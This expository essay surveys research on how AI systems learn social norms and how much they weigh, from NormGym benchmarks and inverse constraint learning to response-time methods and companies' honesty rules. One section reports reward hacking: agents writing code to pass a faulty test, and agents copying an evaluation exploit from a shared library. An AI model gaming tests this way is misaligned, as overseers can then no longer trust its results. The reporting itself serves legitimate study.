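The table shows how often newcomers in the café reached both goals without violating a norm. *Access* norms govern where agents may go, *procedure* norms how or when they may move, *coordination* norms how they queue, and *allocation* norms who gets which door, seat or space.

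| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm (25 norms) | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% |

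GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when Li and colleagues told it the norm, so it had more trouble learning norms than following them. Four smaller models succeeded less than 4 percent of the time. Models that had learned a norm could usually apply it elsewhere, since Claude Opus 5 still succeeded 51.3 percent of the time in places such as a library or a post office. The human figure counts only the best attempt at each norm, so it shows that people can solve the tasks but not how well they usually do.

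### What the models learned from

The models' descriptions of the norm improved most after their own violations, less after another agent's violation, and hardly at all after other agents complied. The stronger models made most of their progress in the first 50 steps and then stopped improving, even though they kept breaking the norm. People who played the game said they learned mainly from watching others, or equally from watching others and from their own mistakes.

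In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, and the model kept its belief. It changed its mind only when it received a penalty itself. The game marks every violation, so one unpenalized move was enough to refute the belief. Even if only one violation in ten drew a penalty, the chance of 173 in a row going unpunished would be about one in 80 million.

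The game may have made the models' own violations easier to learn from than other agents' behavior. A red X appeared in the picture for every violation, but the written prompt mentioned only the newcomer's own sanctions. The detailed memory covered ten steps, so most of the 173 moves were no longer in it by step 96. The newcomer also couldn't see the other agents' goals. An agent leaving by the left door is good evidence of a norm only if another door would have been more convenient, which the newcomer often couldn't know.

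Li and colleagues then tried to train a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to learn norms better. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Before training, it never succeeded at the full task.

| What the model practiced | Score on the practiced task, before and after | Success in the full game afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choosing a permitted action | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
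| Judging whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0% |
| Choosing and judging together | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model got much better at what it practiced, but it still barely revised its beliefs after seeing what others did or what happened to them. A larger model might have gained more.

Penalties can also teach a system to do nothing. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train simpler systems from scratch, a separate one for each norm. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one type of system completed all of its café tasks but rarely followed the norm. With penalties, it completed only 10.7 percent of its tasks and still followed the norm while completing them just 8 percent of the time. It waited on more than half of its steps, which avoids most penalties without requiring it to know the norm.

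Li and colleagues designed every test so that a newcomer who ignored the norm and took the shortest route would break it. This prevents a newcomer from complying by accident, but it also means that the experiment can't show whether norms that take little effort to follow are harder to learn than norms that take more. The experiment also doesn't test whether a model has learned how much a norm matters. Each violation deducts 20 points and each step deducts 0.1, so complying is worthwhile even if it takes 100 extra steps, and a model that knows what the norm requires doesn't have to weigh the norm against the extra steps.

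### Copying habits along with norms

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) used exclusion as the sanction in *Reading the Room*. A small language model joins two others that are discussing exam questions. The group has a hidden norm, such as including a star symbol or replacing the word "a" with the invented word "velmish". If the newcomer breaks the norm, the others answer only "No response." and withhold reasoning that would have helped it answer the question.

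This sanction is much less informative than a red X on a particular move. The newcomer learns that something in its message was wrong, but the problem could be a missing symbol, the length, the opening word or anything else.

Newcomers that only had a memory of past discussions mostly failed to learn the norm, even when they ran on a version of Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. Wynn and colleagues then added a second model that edited the newcomer's messages before the newcomer sent them. The most successful editor imitated the group's messages and did not use information about which of the newcomer's messages the group had refused. It followed the norm 61 percent of the time on average. An editor that compared accepted and refused messages learned some norms very well and others not at all. In this experiment, a method that copied compliance did better than one that also used sanctions.

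When group members have personal habits that the group doesn't enforce, an editor can mistake those habits for norms. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning symbol, but the editor decided that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish". Editors that followed the real norm more often also tended to copy more of these habits. Editors that paid attention to refusals copied somewhat fewer.

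Copying everything a group does is reasonable when copying takes no effort. If there is even a small chance that the group requires a star on messages, a newcomer might as well add one. But a newcomer who always adds the star will never find out that it was optional, because they would have to send a message without one and see the group accept it.

Wynn and colleagues therefore gave copying a drawback by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, which would take up about half the limit. The newcomer and its editor both knew about the limit. Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly all the editors, and both fell by more than half with the strongest editing model, Gemma 4 31B. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying the habits, and that this made them follow the norm less and answer less accurately.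 Preschoolers, by contrast, copied fewer pointless actions in earlier research when copying had a drawback for them. But the sonnets may also have made the norm harder to spot, so copying may not explain the whole decline.

Li and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which banned a particular door, and in one of these cases it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queuing and right of way.

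Differences between the two experiments could explain the disagreement. GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the models Wynn and colleagues used, and Li and colleagues tested only norms it had already learned perfectly. The sanctions in Li and colleagues' experiment also pointed to a specific move. They measured whether the newcomer still reached its goals without breaking the norm, so a newcomer that copied a harmless habit could get a perfect score, whereas Wynn and colleagues counted any copied habit as a failure to tell norms from habits.

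Even the best models in NormGym described rules that didn't exist. In Claude Opus 5's final descriptions, 43 percent of the rules were neither part of the norm nor implied by it. The model once described a queuing norm correctly but added an exit route and several areas to keep out of. Someone who follows extra rules may never be sanctioned for it, so sanctions do little to correct this mistake.

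### What trivial rules reveal about a group

When people enforce a trivial rule, they show that they might enforce a serious one too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish important rules, which directly benefit other people when someone follows them, from *silly rules*, which don't. Speed limits are important in this sense and dress codes are silly, although people may care deeply about both. Some silly rules take a lot of effort to follow, such as those that lead Awá men to spend hours on arrows they will never use, but many take little.

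A newcomer may want to know whether others would step in if someone cheated her. If cheating is rare, she could wait years to find out. But if the group also has rules about clothes, greetings and table manners, she will often see whether people enforce those.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this with a group in which some members punish violations and others don't. Staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half of its members are punishers. Members estimate the share of punishers from interactions governed by either important or silly rules. If 90 percent of interactions involve silly rules, a member who has been through five important interactions has also seen about 45 silly ones. The standard error of her estimate is then about 7 percentage points, compared with 22 if she had seen only the five important ones.

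In their simulations, each group had 100 members who had become unsure how many others would punish violations. When 60 percent were punishers, about three quarters of the groups with 90 percent silly rules survived, with around 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost more of their members. When only 40 percent were punishers, so that members would do better to leave, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. But silly rules were a burden when members already knew how many punishers there were. Showing that they would punish violations left members worse off, and if this loss was large enough, groups with many silly rules collapsed more often.

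An AI can therefore learn about people from how they enforce a norm that is easy to follow, even if their following it reveals little about how much they care about that norm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI system could treat every rule it sees enforced as equally important. This would work well in ordinary circumstances, but if following all the rules became too burdensome, the system would cut back on important and silly ones alike. How severely people punish violations might help it distinguish important rules from silly ones, but NormGym and *Reading the Room* can't test this because each used the same sanction for every norm.

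Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) found in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* that a silly rule can also help agents learn to enforce and follow an important one. Their simulated agents collect 24 types of berry, one of them poisonous. The poison takes effect only after 100 steps, cutting the value of each later berry from four points to one. Agents can fire a beam at each other, which takes 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. In some groups, eating the poisonous berry is taboo, and anyone who breaks the taboo appears to the others in a different color. An agent that hits a violator receives 35 points, a net gain of 15.

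Only groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry learned to avoid it, and they avoided it better when a second taboo covered a harmless berry. With two taboos, agents at first broke more rules and received more punishment, which gave them more practice at enforcement. They learned to punish violators before they learned to avoid the forbidden berries. They were also less likely to relapse into punishing innocent agents.

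The second taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, and the benefit tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify. Köster and colleagues also made the problem easier than it would be for a real newcomer. The simulation supplied the rules, marked every violator, and rewarded agents for enforcement, whereas a diner who scolds a stranger usually gets nothing for it.

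None of these experiments varied how much it costs to follow a particular norm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the cost of showing that one would punish a violation, and Wynn and colleagues varied the cost of copying irrelevant habits. Köster and colleagues varied the number of players, the number of berry types and the delay before the poison took effect. Researchers could vary the cost of following a norm in NormGym by keeping the rule that everyone must leave by the left door and moving that door farther from the seats. If newcomers could see where the others had been sitting, they should learn more from each compliant exit as the detour grew. The amount they learn from each sanction should stay about the same.

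### When others get away with it

If people can learn a norm from sanctions, they can also learn that nobody enforces it when sanctions are missing. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests for their code was faulty. Agents could be honest and either submit correct code that failed this test or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code that passed it anyway, which the instructions forbade.

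When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of which submissions had succeeded. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. The cause was a statement in the team instructions that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When Vaid gave this statement to agents working alone, 30 of 68 (44 percent) cheated. The rule against cheating was the same, but the agents now had a reason to think nobody would enforce it.

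In later rounds, the record labeled code that passed the tests as accepted and all other code as rejected. Successful cheats were thus labeled accepted, while correct code that failed only the faulty test was labeled rejected. An agent that treated these labels as sanctions would have learned the rule backwards. The agents also had a strong reason to cheat, because following the rule could mean failing the task. So these results don't show how agents would respond to violations of a norm that they lose almost nothing by following.

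A similar problem arose without anyone trying to provoke it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind case study in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems and shared every successful submission in a common library. One agent found a way to exploit the evaluation system, and others copied it from the library. Some were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure. Other agents eventually objected. They had a channel for reporting bugs and grievances, but nobody was actively monitoring it.

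## Which situations and measurements recover a norm's weight?

When everyone follows a norm and nobody has occasion to object, an observer can still try to learn the norm's weight by changing what compliance costs, or by recording more than whether people complied. The simplest change is to move the tray rack. Suppose diners return 95.3 percent of their trays when the rack is two minutes away and 73.1 percent when it is four minutes away. The log-odds of complying are then 3 and 1. In the logit model, the log-odds equal *b*(*w* − *c*), so they fall by *b* for each extra minute. Here they fall by 2 over two minutes, so *b* is 1. They would reach zero at a cost of 5 minutes, so *w* is 5.

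### Watching people under different conditions

Cao and colleagues showed that when behavior unfolds over several steps, observing it in one environment leaves a number undetermined for each situation, and that observing it in a second, sufficiently different environment can determine those numbers. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this result into a condition that is easy to check.

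With *n* situations, each environment leaves *n* unknowns, so two environments leave 2*n*. If people have the same reward in both, each action in each situation gives an equation linking the two sets of unknowns. With *k* actions per situation, that makes *n* × *k* equations. The observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, exactly when these equations determine all but one of the unknowns. One always remains, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change behavior. A researcher can check this condition before observing anyone, since it depends only on how the two environments work and how much people discount the future.

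Watching diners in a cafeteria where an attendant takes trays out of their hands would distinguish the two reward functions that looked alike in an ordinary cafeteria. Diners rewarded for racking a tray would pick theirs up about half the time, while diners rewarded for picking it up would do so nearly always.

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments the learner observes. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the environment changes regardless of what people do, as the weather does. A diner may love sunshine, but she gets the same amount whether or not she returns her tray, so her behavior can't show how much she values it. This doesn't matter to someone learning the tray norm, because her love of sunshine doesn't affect what she does with the tray.

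A bigger problem in practice is that two conditions can meet the requirement and still provide very little information. Suppose the true values are *w* = 5 and *b* = 1, and the observer knows neither. About 20 choices, split between costs of 4 and 6, would give an estimate of *w* with a standard error of roughly half a minute. With costs of 0 and 1, the observer would need about 30,000 choices for the same precision. Rolland and colleagues also warn that their check can mislead a researcher who has only estimates of how the environments work, because small errors can change its result.

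These results assume that people want the same things in every condition, but a norm's weight may change between conditions. In the lost-wallet experiment, honesty carried more weight when it cost more. If a cafeteria moved its tray rack four minutes away, diners might conclude that the staff no longer cared about trays. Compliance would then fall partly because of the walk and partly because the norm had weakened, and an observer who attributed the whole drop to the walk would get the norm's weight wrong.

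For cases where nobody can change the conditions or collect more data, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes acting on an average of the rewards that fit the behavior. Averaging avoids extreme guesses but adds no information about the norm.

### Choosing the next question

In *active learning*, a system chooses which question to ask or which situation to observe next. A common rule is to pick the question whose answer the system can least predict. In the logit model, the answer is least predictable when the cost of following the norm equals the norm's weight. Since the weight is unknown, the system sets the cost at its current estimate of the weight. It raises the estimate if the person complies and lowers it if the person refuses, then asks about a cost equal to the new estimate.

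This works very quickly for someone who is perfectly consistent. Suppose we know only that her weight is between 0 and 16 minutes. The first question tests a cost of 8 minutes, the second tests 4 or 12 depending on her answer, and each answer halves the remaining range. After ten questions the range is less than one second wide.

With noisy choices, the advantage is smaller but still large. Suppose *b* is 1 and the system assigns equal probability to 2 and 8 as the weight a diner gives the norm, so identifying the weight takes one bit of information. A choice at a cost of 5 provides 0.72 bits on average, and a choice at a cost of 0 provides 0.06.

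An unpredictable choice isn't always informative. If a diner is on the phone and decides more or less at random whether to leave her tray, the system can't predict what she will do, however much effort returning it takes, and it learns nothing by watching her. A better rule therefore subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the system knew how much weight she gives the norm. The figures of 0.72 and 0.06 include this subtraction.

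*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) tested a strategy that favors close choices, in simulations where a system searches for the option a person likes best. When the system was given the person's preferences and unlimited time, the strategy beat one that gave close choices no priority, except when preferences were so strong that hardly any choices were close. In more realistic simulations, where the system had to estimate the preferences in limited time, the strategy did worse. People take longer over close choices, and the system has no way to identify those choices in advance.

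A system could also ask people whether they would return a tray to a rack five minutes away, but they can say yes without making the walk. In the studies of social mindfulness, people who only imagined a choice were much less considerate than people who took a real pen while a stranger waited. The stranger's presence may explain much of that gap, but the gap is still a reason not to treat answers about imagined situations as a measure of what people would do.

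Real tests burden the people involved. To estimate a weight of 5, an observer needs to watch about 16 diners at a cost of 5. About eight would comply, walking for 40 minutes in total, and the other eight would leave their trays for someone else to clear. That is tolerable for one norm in one cafeteria, but an AI system would need to learn hundreds of norms in many places. The most informative tests also lead half the people to break the norm, and few people would accept that as a way to measure how much they care about honesty.

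### Looking for what people pass up

*Inverse constraint learning* looks for rules in the opportunities people pass up. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a household robot that should know not to break plates, whether its owner has asked it to make toast or clean the dishes. The owner is unlikely to think of mentioning the rule. The method starts with demonstrations and a known reward for the task, and then proceeds as follows:

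1. Work out what someone who cared only about the task's reward would do.
2. Compare this with the demonstrations, and choose the rule that best separates the two by forbidding what the reward-seeker does and the demonstrators don't.
3. Work out the reward-seeker's best behavior under that rule.
4. Repeat the comparison with the new behavior, and keep adjusting the rule.

Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, this produces behavior that earns at least as much as the demonstrators' and breaks the true rule hardly more often than they do. The guarantee covers the task in the demonstrations, but the system may not have found the true rule, which matters once the task changes.

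The reward-seeker in the first step is the norm-blind baseline, and the method learns from differences between its behavior and the demonstrators'. If nobody is tempted to break a rule, there is no difference to learn from. Suppose a cafeteria bars diners from a staff corridor that leads away from the exit. People on their way out would walk past it even if they were allowed in, so an AI can't learn the rule by watching them leave.

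*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) shows how much learning a rule from behavior depends on whether people could have gained by breaking it. In the paper's example, people cross a grid of 25 cells by the shortest permitted route, and an observer has to work out which cells are forbidden, with about 33.5 million possibilities. Four demonstrations show that certain cells are allowed, which leaves 256 possibilities. Every shorter route that people passed up must have included at least one forbidden cell, and this reduces the possibilities to three. No further task could distinguish these three, because none offers a shorter route through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

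Chou and colleagues also prove that an observer can be certain only about the outer edge of a forbidden area. Any shortcut through the middle also crosses the edge, so people would avoid the shortcut even if the middle were allowed.

People with different goals face different temptations, so it helps to observe people with a variety of goals. A diner looking for the restroom might save a minute by using the staff corridor, so if she goes the long way round, her detour reveals a rule that the departing diners' behavior couldn't. Kim and colleagues tested this idea with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through at a penalty. From demonstrations of one task, their method inferred walls that didn't exist, which would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a rule from each task separately and then combining the ten rules also failed. When the method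 searched for a single rule that fitted all ten tasks, it recovered most of the maze.

Even so, identifying a rule completely would take an enormous variety of tasks. Kim and colleagues' condition requires as many different demonstrators as there are combinations of situation and action, and each demonstrator must be able to do better by breaking the rule. They consider this unrealistic, and show instead that a system that has seen enough tasks will do well on average on new tasks of the same kind.

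Differences in taste can help in the same way as differences in goals. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated travelers crossing a small grid. Some preferred grass and others preferred rocks, but none could enter water. Their method was not given each traveler's taste, but it found 95.5 percent of the forbidden cells on average. About 13 percent of the cells it marked as forbidden were allowed. An unvisited cell is strong evidence of a rule if it lies on the best routes, but almost no evidence if it is out of the way.

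These methods also require information about why people passed something up. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, point out that if demonstrators depart from the expected behavior for reasons unrelated to safety, the system will learn that some safe situations are forbidden. For example, if a diner avoids the corridor because it smells of bleach, the system would learn that the corridor is forbidden.

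Earlier methods often learned by trying out forbidden behavior or by studying records of people who may have broken the rule. The method in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) does neither. It uses the demonstrations to learn how actions affect the environment, then makes small random changes to the demonstrated actions, simulates the results, and keeps the alternatives that would have earned more reward. If the demonstrators were acting optimally and the simulation is accurate, each of these alternatives must break the rule somewhere, so the method treats them as examples of violations.

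In four simulated mazes, the forbidden area it inferred overlapped with the true one by 71 percent on average, compared with 43 percent for an earlier method. Overlap here is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. In five simulated robot tasks, policies trained with its rules committed 35 to 97 percent fewer violations than the earlier method's policies, even though the earlier method had also learned from 200,000 recorded steps of behavior that might include violations.

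This removes the need for real violations but not the need for temptation. The system keeps any alternative that appears to earn more, even slightly. Suppose leaving a tray saves a diner no time. The system will treat leaving it as forbidden if the simulation overestimates the saving by two seconds, but not if it underestimates the saving by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how accurate the simulation is for behavior outside the demonstrations, and their main method requires a known reward.

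Constraint learning also treats a norm as a rule that people never break, in effect giving it infinite weight. Chou and colleagues defend this for cases such as a car that must avoid collisions, but it doesn't suit minor norms, which people regularly break. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't represent a speed limit that drivers generally respect but occasionally exceed. Any act of compliance gives only a lower bound on a norm's weight. If a diner takes a one-minute detour around the corridor, we learn only that the rule is worth at least a minute to them.

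### Timing the choice

Two people who make the same choice may take very different amounts of time over it. Psychologists often explain this with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which evidence for each option builds up until there is enough to decide. Picture a point that starts at 0 and moves randomly up and down, with a steady drift, *v*, toward the better option. The person complies if the point reaches +1 first and refuses if it reaches −1 first. The model then gives

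P(comply) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*v*))

mean decision time = tanh(*v*) / *v*

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1, and the unit of time is the average time a person takes when the options are equally good. The first formula is the logit model again, with 2*v* in place of *b*(*w* − *c*). If *b* is 1 and the cost is 0, a weight of 5 gives a drift of 2.5, and a weight of 10 gives a drift of 5. Doubling the weight raises the compliance rate only from 99.3 to 99.995 percent, but halves the average decision time, from 0.39 to 0.20.

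An observer who knows only the choices would need about 450 compliant acts in a row for the evidence to favor a weight of 10 over a weight of 5 by 20 to 1. If the observer also knew the decision times, ten choices would usually be enough to distinguish the two weights. To combine the two kinds of data, researchers can score compliance as +1 and refusal as −1, then divide the average score by the average decision time to get the drift.

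Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove that when a system learns from choices alone, its error grows exponentially with the strength of people's preferences. When the system also uses response times, the error grows much more slowly. The table applies their formulas to a norm that costs nothing to follow. The last two columns show roughly how many choices an observer would need to estimate the norm's weight with a standard error of half a minute.

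| Weight at a cost of 0 | Compliance | Mean decision time | Choices needed, without times | Choices needed, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 1.00 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 38 | 21 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.39 | 600 | 40 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.20 | 88,000 | 80 |

Decision times therefore help most with norms that people care about and can follow easily, where choices reveal least. They don't help with minor norms. People take almost as long to decide when a norm has a weight of 0.2 as when there is no norm, so telling the two apart takes as many choices as before.

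*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* reached the same conclusion by simulation, using three datasets of people's choices and response times. The system was consistently better at finding the option a person liked best when it used response times as well as choices, mainly because it learned more from strong preferences. But the researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant before running the simulations, so the results may not carry over to people whose decisions don't fit that model. Sawarni and colleagues' largest test, on a collection of about 500,000 generated images, used simulated choices and times.

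Later work uses response times where people's preferences differ. Suppose half the diners have a weight of 0 and the other half a weight of 10, and using the rack takes no effort. Together they return 75 percent of their trays, from which an observer would infer a single weight of 1.1, although the average is 5. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) aims to estimate such averages from choices and response times when nobody knows which person gave which answer. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that choices alone aren't always enough for a model to adapt to new people from a few examples of their preferences, and that response times can supply the missing information.

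Raters almost always agree when comparing polite and rude replies, so these comparisons seem well suited to the method, but raters spend much of their time reading. Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks this time may depend on the text, so a rater may look undecided only because the replies were long. Crowdworkers also get distracted. Outside such tasks, it is often unclear when to start timing. For example, a camera can record a diner walking to the rack but not when she decided to go.

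A fast choice can also come from habit, and timing it can then increase an observer's error. Suppose a diner gives the norm no weight but is so used to returning trays that she starts at 0.76 instead of 0. With no drift, she complies 88 percent of the time and takes 0.42 units of time on average. An observer would infer a weight of 2 from her choices alone. An observer who also timed her and assumed that she started from 0 would infer 3.6.

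The times do contain a clue to the habit. In this model, a diner without the habit takes as long on average to refuse as to comply, while the habitual diner takes more than four times as long to refuse, because her point has much further to travel. But an observer has to see her leave her tray several times to notice this, and people rarely break a norm that is both habitual and easy to follow.

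## Does stating the norm in words solve the problem?

Instead of timing diners or moving the rack, a newcomer could ask someone about the trays. "Everyone takes theirs back, even in a hurry," a diner might answer, "but nobody expects it of someone on crutches." The newcomer now knows that there is a norm, what it requires, roughly how much it matters and when it doesn't apply. The answer is equally useful whether the rack is beside the exit or on another floor. People can also describe norms that nobody breaks. A visitor to a church will probably see nobody shouting or doing a jigsaw puzzle. She can't learn by watching which would cause more offense, but any member of the congregation could tell her.

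But saying that a norm matters is also very easy. Suppose 80 percent of diners who give the tray norm a weight of 5 would call it very important, and so would 40 percent of those who give it a weight of 2. Hearing a diner call it very important then favors a weight of 5 over a weight of 2 by 2 to 1. This is as much evidence as seeing about six trays returned to a rack that takes no effort to use. That is a lot for one sentence, but it is far from conclusive.

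A developer who writes a rule for an AI decides how much the AI should care about a norm, rather than giving it evidence of how much people care. The rule can therefore be stricter than what people practice. In the earlier example of the unwanted present, a system that perfectly learned the weight people give honesty, 3.6, would still lie about four presents in five. To lie about only one in a thousand, it would need a weight of about 11.9, which it couldn't learn from watching any number of people.

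### What two companies have written about white lies

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. Its example of a white lie is telling someone that you love a gift you dislike. Anthropic acknowledges that many people find this acceptable, but writes that "Claude should not even tell white lies of this kind." One of its reasons is that Claude talks with so many people that a lie that seems kind in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

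Giving the reason for a rule helps with cases the rule doesn't mention. A system that had learned only not to lie about gifts would have to guess whether it could lie about haircuts. If it had also learned that the rule protects trust, it would have a clear reason not to lie about either. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), Anthropic now emphasizes the rationale behind each principle for this purpose, whereas earlier versions of the constitution listed standalone rules.

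OpenAI (2025) also ruled out white lies in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. In the document's example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. The model can offer sympathy and advice and say that it has no way to predict this, but it shouldn't say it is sure she will.

| | Anthropic, January 2026 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
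|---|---|---|
| Status of honesty | Close to an absolute rule, but not one | A default that only explicit instructions can override |
| What the model may do instead of lying | Keep its opinion to itself, or choose which truths to emphasize | Admit uncertainty and offer support |
| False statements that don't break the rule | Role-play, persuasive essays, lies the user asks for | Invented statistics for a satirical article |
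| A company wants to hide which model its product uses | The model may decline to confirm it but must not deny it | The model may say it isn't sure |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives honesty a numerical weight. Anthropic wants Claude to "basically never" lie, which suggests a very high weight but leaves room for exceptions. OpenAI ranks a model's options when a truthful answer would reveal something the model's instructions explicitly mark as confidential. From best to worst, they are: refusing to answer, misleading by omission, lying outright, and revealing the secret. The model still has to work out how to handle conflicts the ranking doesn't cover.

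Small differences in wording can also change what a rule covers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says its models should be polite but stop short of white lies "that could amount to sycophancy" and harm the user's interests. A reader could take this to allow a white lie that does neither, such as pretending to enjoy a joke, although the October version of the Spec leaves no such gap. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two updates to the Spec after the October version, in December 2025 and August 2026. The notes don't mention white lies for either update, but both included minor edits that the notes don't list.

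### How a written rule enters training

Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, has a model correct its own answers. Suppose a user asks the model what it thinks of a mediocre poem, and the model calls the poem wonderful. The developers then show the model its reply and the principle against white lies, and ask it to criticize the reply. The model points out that the praise is false and rewrites the reply, perhaps praising one good image and suggesting a stronger ending. The developers train the model on the rewritten reply. In a second stage, a model chooses which reply in each pair better follows the principles, and the developers use its choices as ratings for further training. InfoQ reports that Anthropic uses the current constitution to generate example conversations and rankings of responses.

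This method lets developers choose which situations the model learns from. People seldom have to choose between a truthful answer and keeping a customer, so records of ordinary conversations contain few examples of that choice, but a developer can ask a model to write thousands. The principle determines which answer is better, so the developer doesn't have to infer from the demonstrations how much honesty should count.

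A second method, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason about the rules before it answers:

1. The developers give a model a question along with the relevant part of the specification. The model reasons about how the rules apply, then answers.
2. Another model, which also has the specification, grades the results, and the developers keep the best ones.
3. The developers train the model on the question, the reasoning and the answer, but leave out the specification, so the model has to learn to recall the rules on its own.
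4. In further training, a grader with access to the specification scores the model's new answers.

When such a model sees the poem, it might recall that it should be kind but must not lie, and look for something it can truthfully praise. Because the model works through the conflict, it is more likely to handle conflicts that didn't come up in training.

Both methods rely on examples as well as principles. OpenAI says that "be honest" is a good value but doesn't settle every decision, and that the examples in the Spec usually involve hard questions near an important boundary. As with the tray rack, these close cases show more about how much honesty matters relative to kindness than easy ones would.

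### Scoring a minor norm separately

A grader giving each answer a single overall score can easily overlook a minor norm among larger concerns such as accuracy and clarity. A *rubric* avoids this by listing requirements for the grader to check one at a time.

Suppose a white lie lowers an answer's overall score by 0.2 points on average, while scores vary by about 1 point for other reasons. If a grader who is asked only whether the answer contains false praise is right 90 percent of the time, one reply from that grader gives as much information about the lie as roughly 88 independent overall scores.

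The norm can still be outweighed when developers combine the results. In a rubric of ten equally weighted requirements, a flattering answer might fail only the one on honesty, while a candid answer fails two on warmth. The flattering answer then wins by nine points to eight. If honesty counts three times as much as each of the others, the candid answer wins by ten to nine. Developers could also reject every answer that contains a lie. A rubric records whether an answer follows a minor norm, but someone still has to decide how much that norm counts, as with the courtesy weight in a scheduling assistant.

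OpenAI uses simpler rubrics to test its models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of 596 prompts, each with its own short rubric, covering 225 specific points of the Spec. Some of these points are very minor. In one case, a developer has told the model to reply with exactly one haiku and nothing else, and a user asks for three. Under the rubric, only a single haiku is acceptable, however helpful three would be.

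A grading model scores each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72 percent of the prompts, o3 on 80 percent and GPT-5 Thinking on 89 percent. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, complied on 84 and 87 percent. Guo and Wolfe point out that older models had trained on earlier versions of the Spec, which accounts for part of the improvement. They also found that the rubrics made grading more accurate, even though the grader could already read the whole Spec.

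We can learn very little about white lies from these percentages. The test has 596 prompts for 225 points, or fewer than three per point on average, so a model that always broke one minor rule would lose only about 0.4 percentage points overall. Looking at that rule alone wouldn't help much either, because a model that told white lies 20 percent of the time would pass three prompts in a row about half the time. Guo and Wolfe call the test a low-resolution view of compliance and advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each prompt is or how often such cases arise.

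### What models learn from text at large

No company could write a rule for every courtesy, but people have described many of them in novels, advice columns and complaints about their neighbors. Researchers have also compiled everyday norms in collections such as Social Chemistry 101 and NormBank. Much of the early work with these collections classified behavior as acceptable or unacceptable, which leaves out differences of degree.

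*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a continuous scale. The researchers combined 37 behaviors, such as laughing, reading and chewing gum, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a bus ride. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 of the 555 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the averages and were closer to them than any participant's ratings were.

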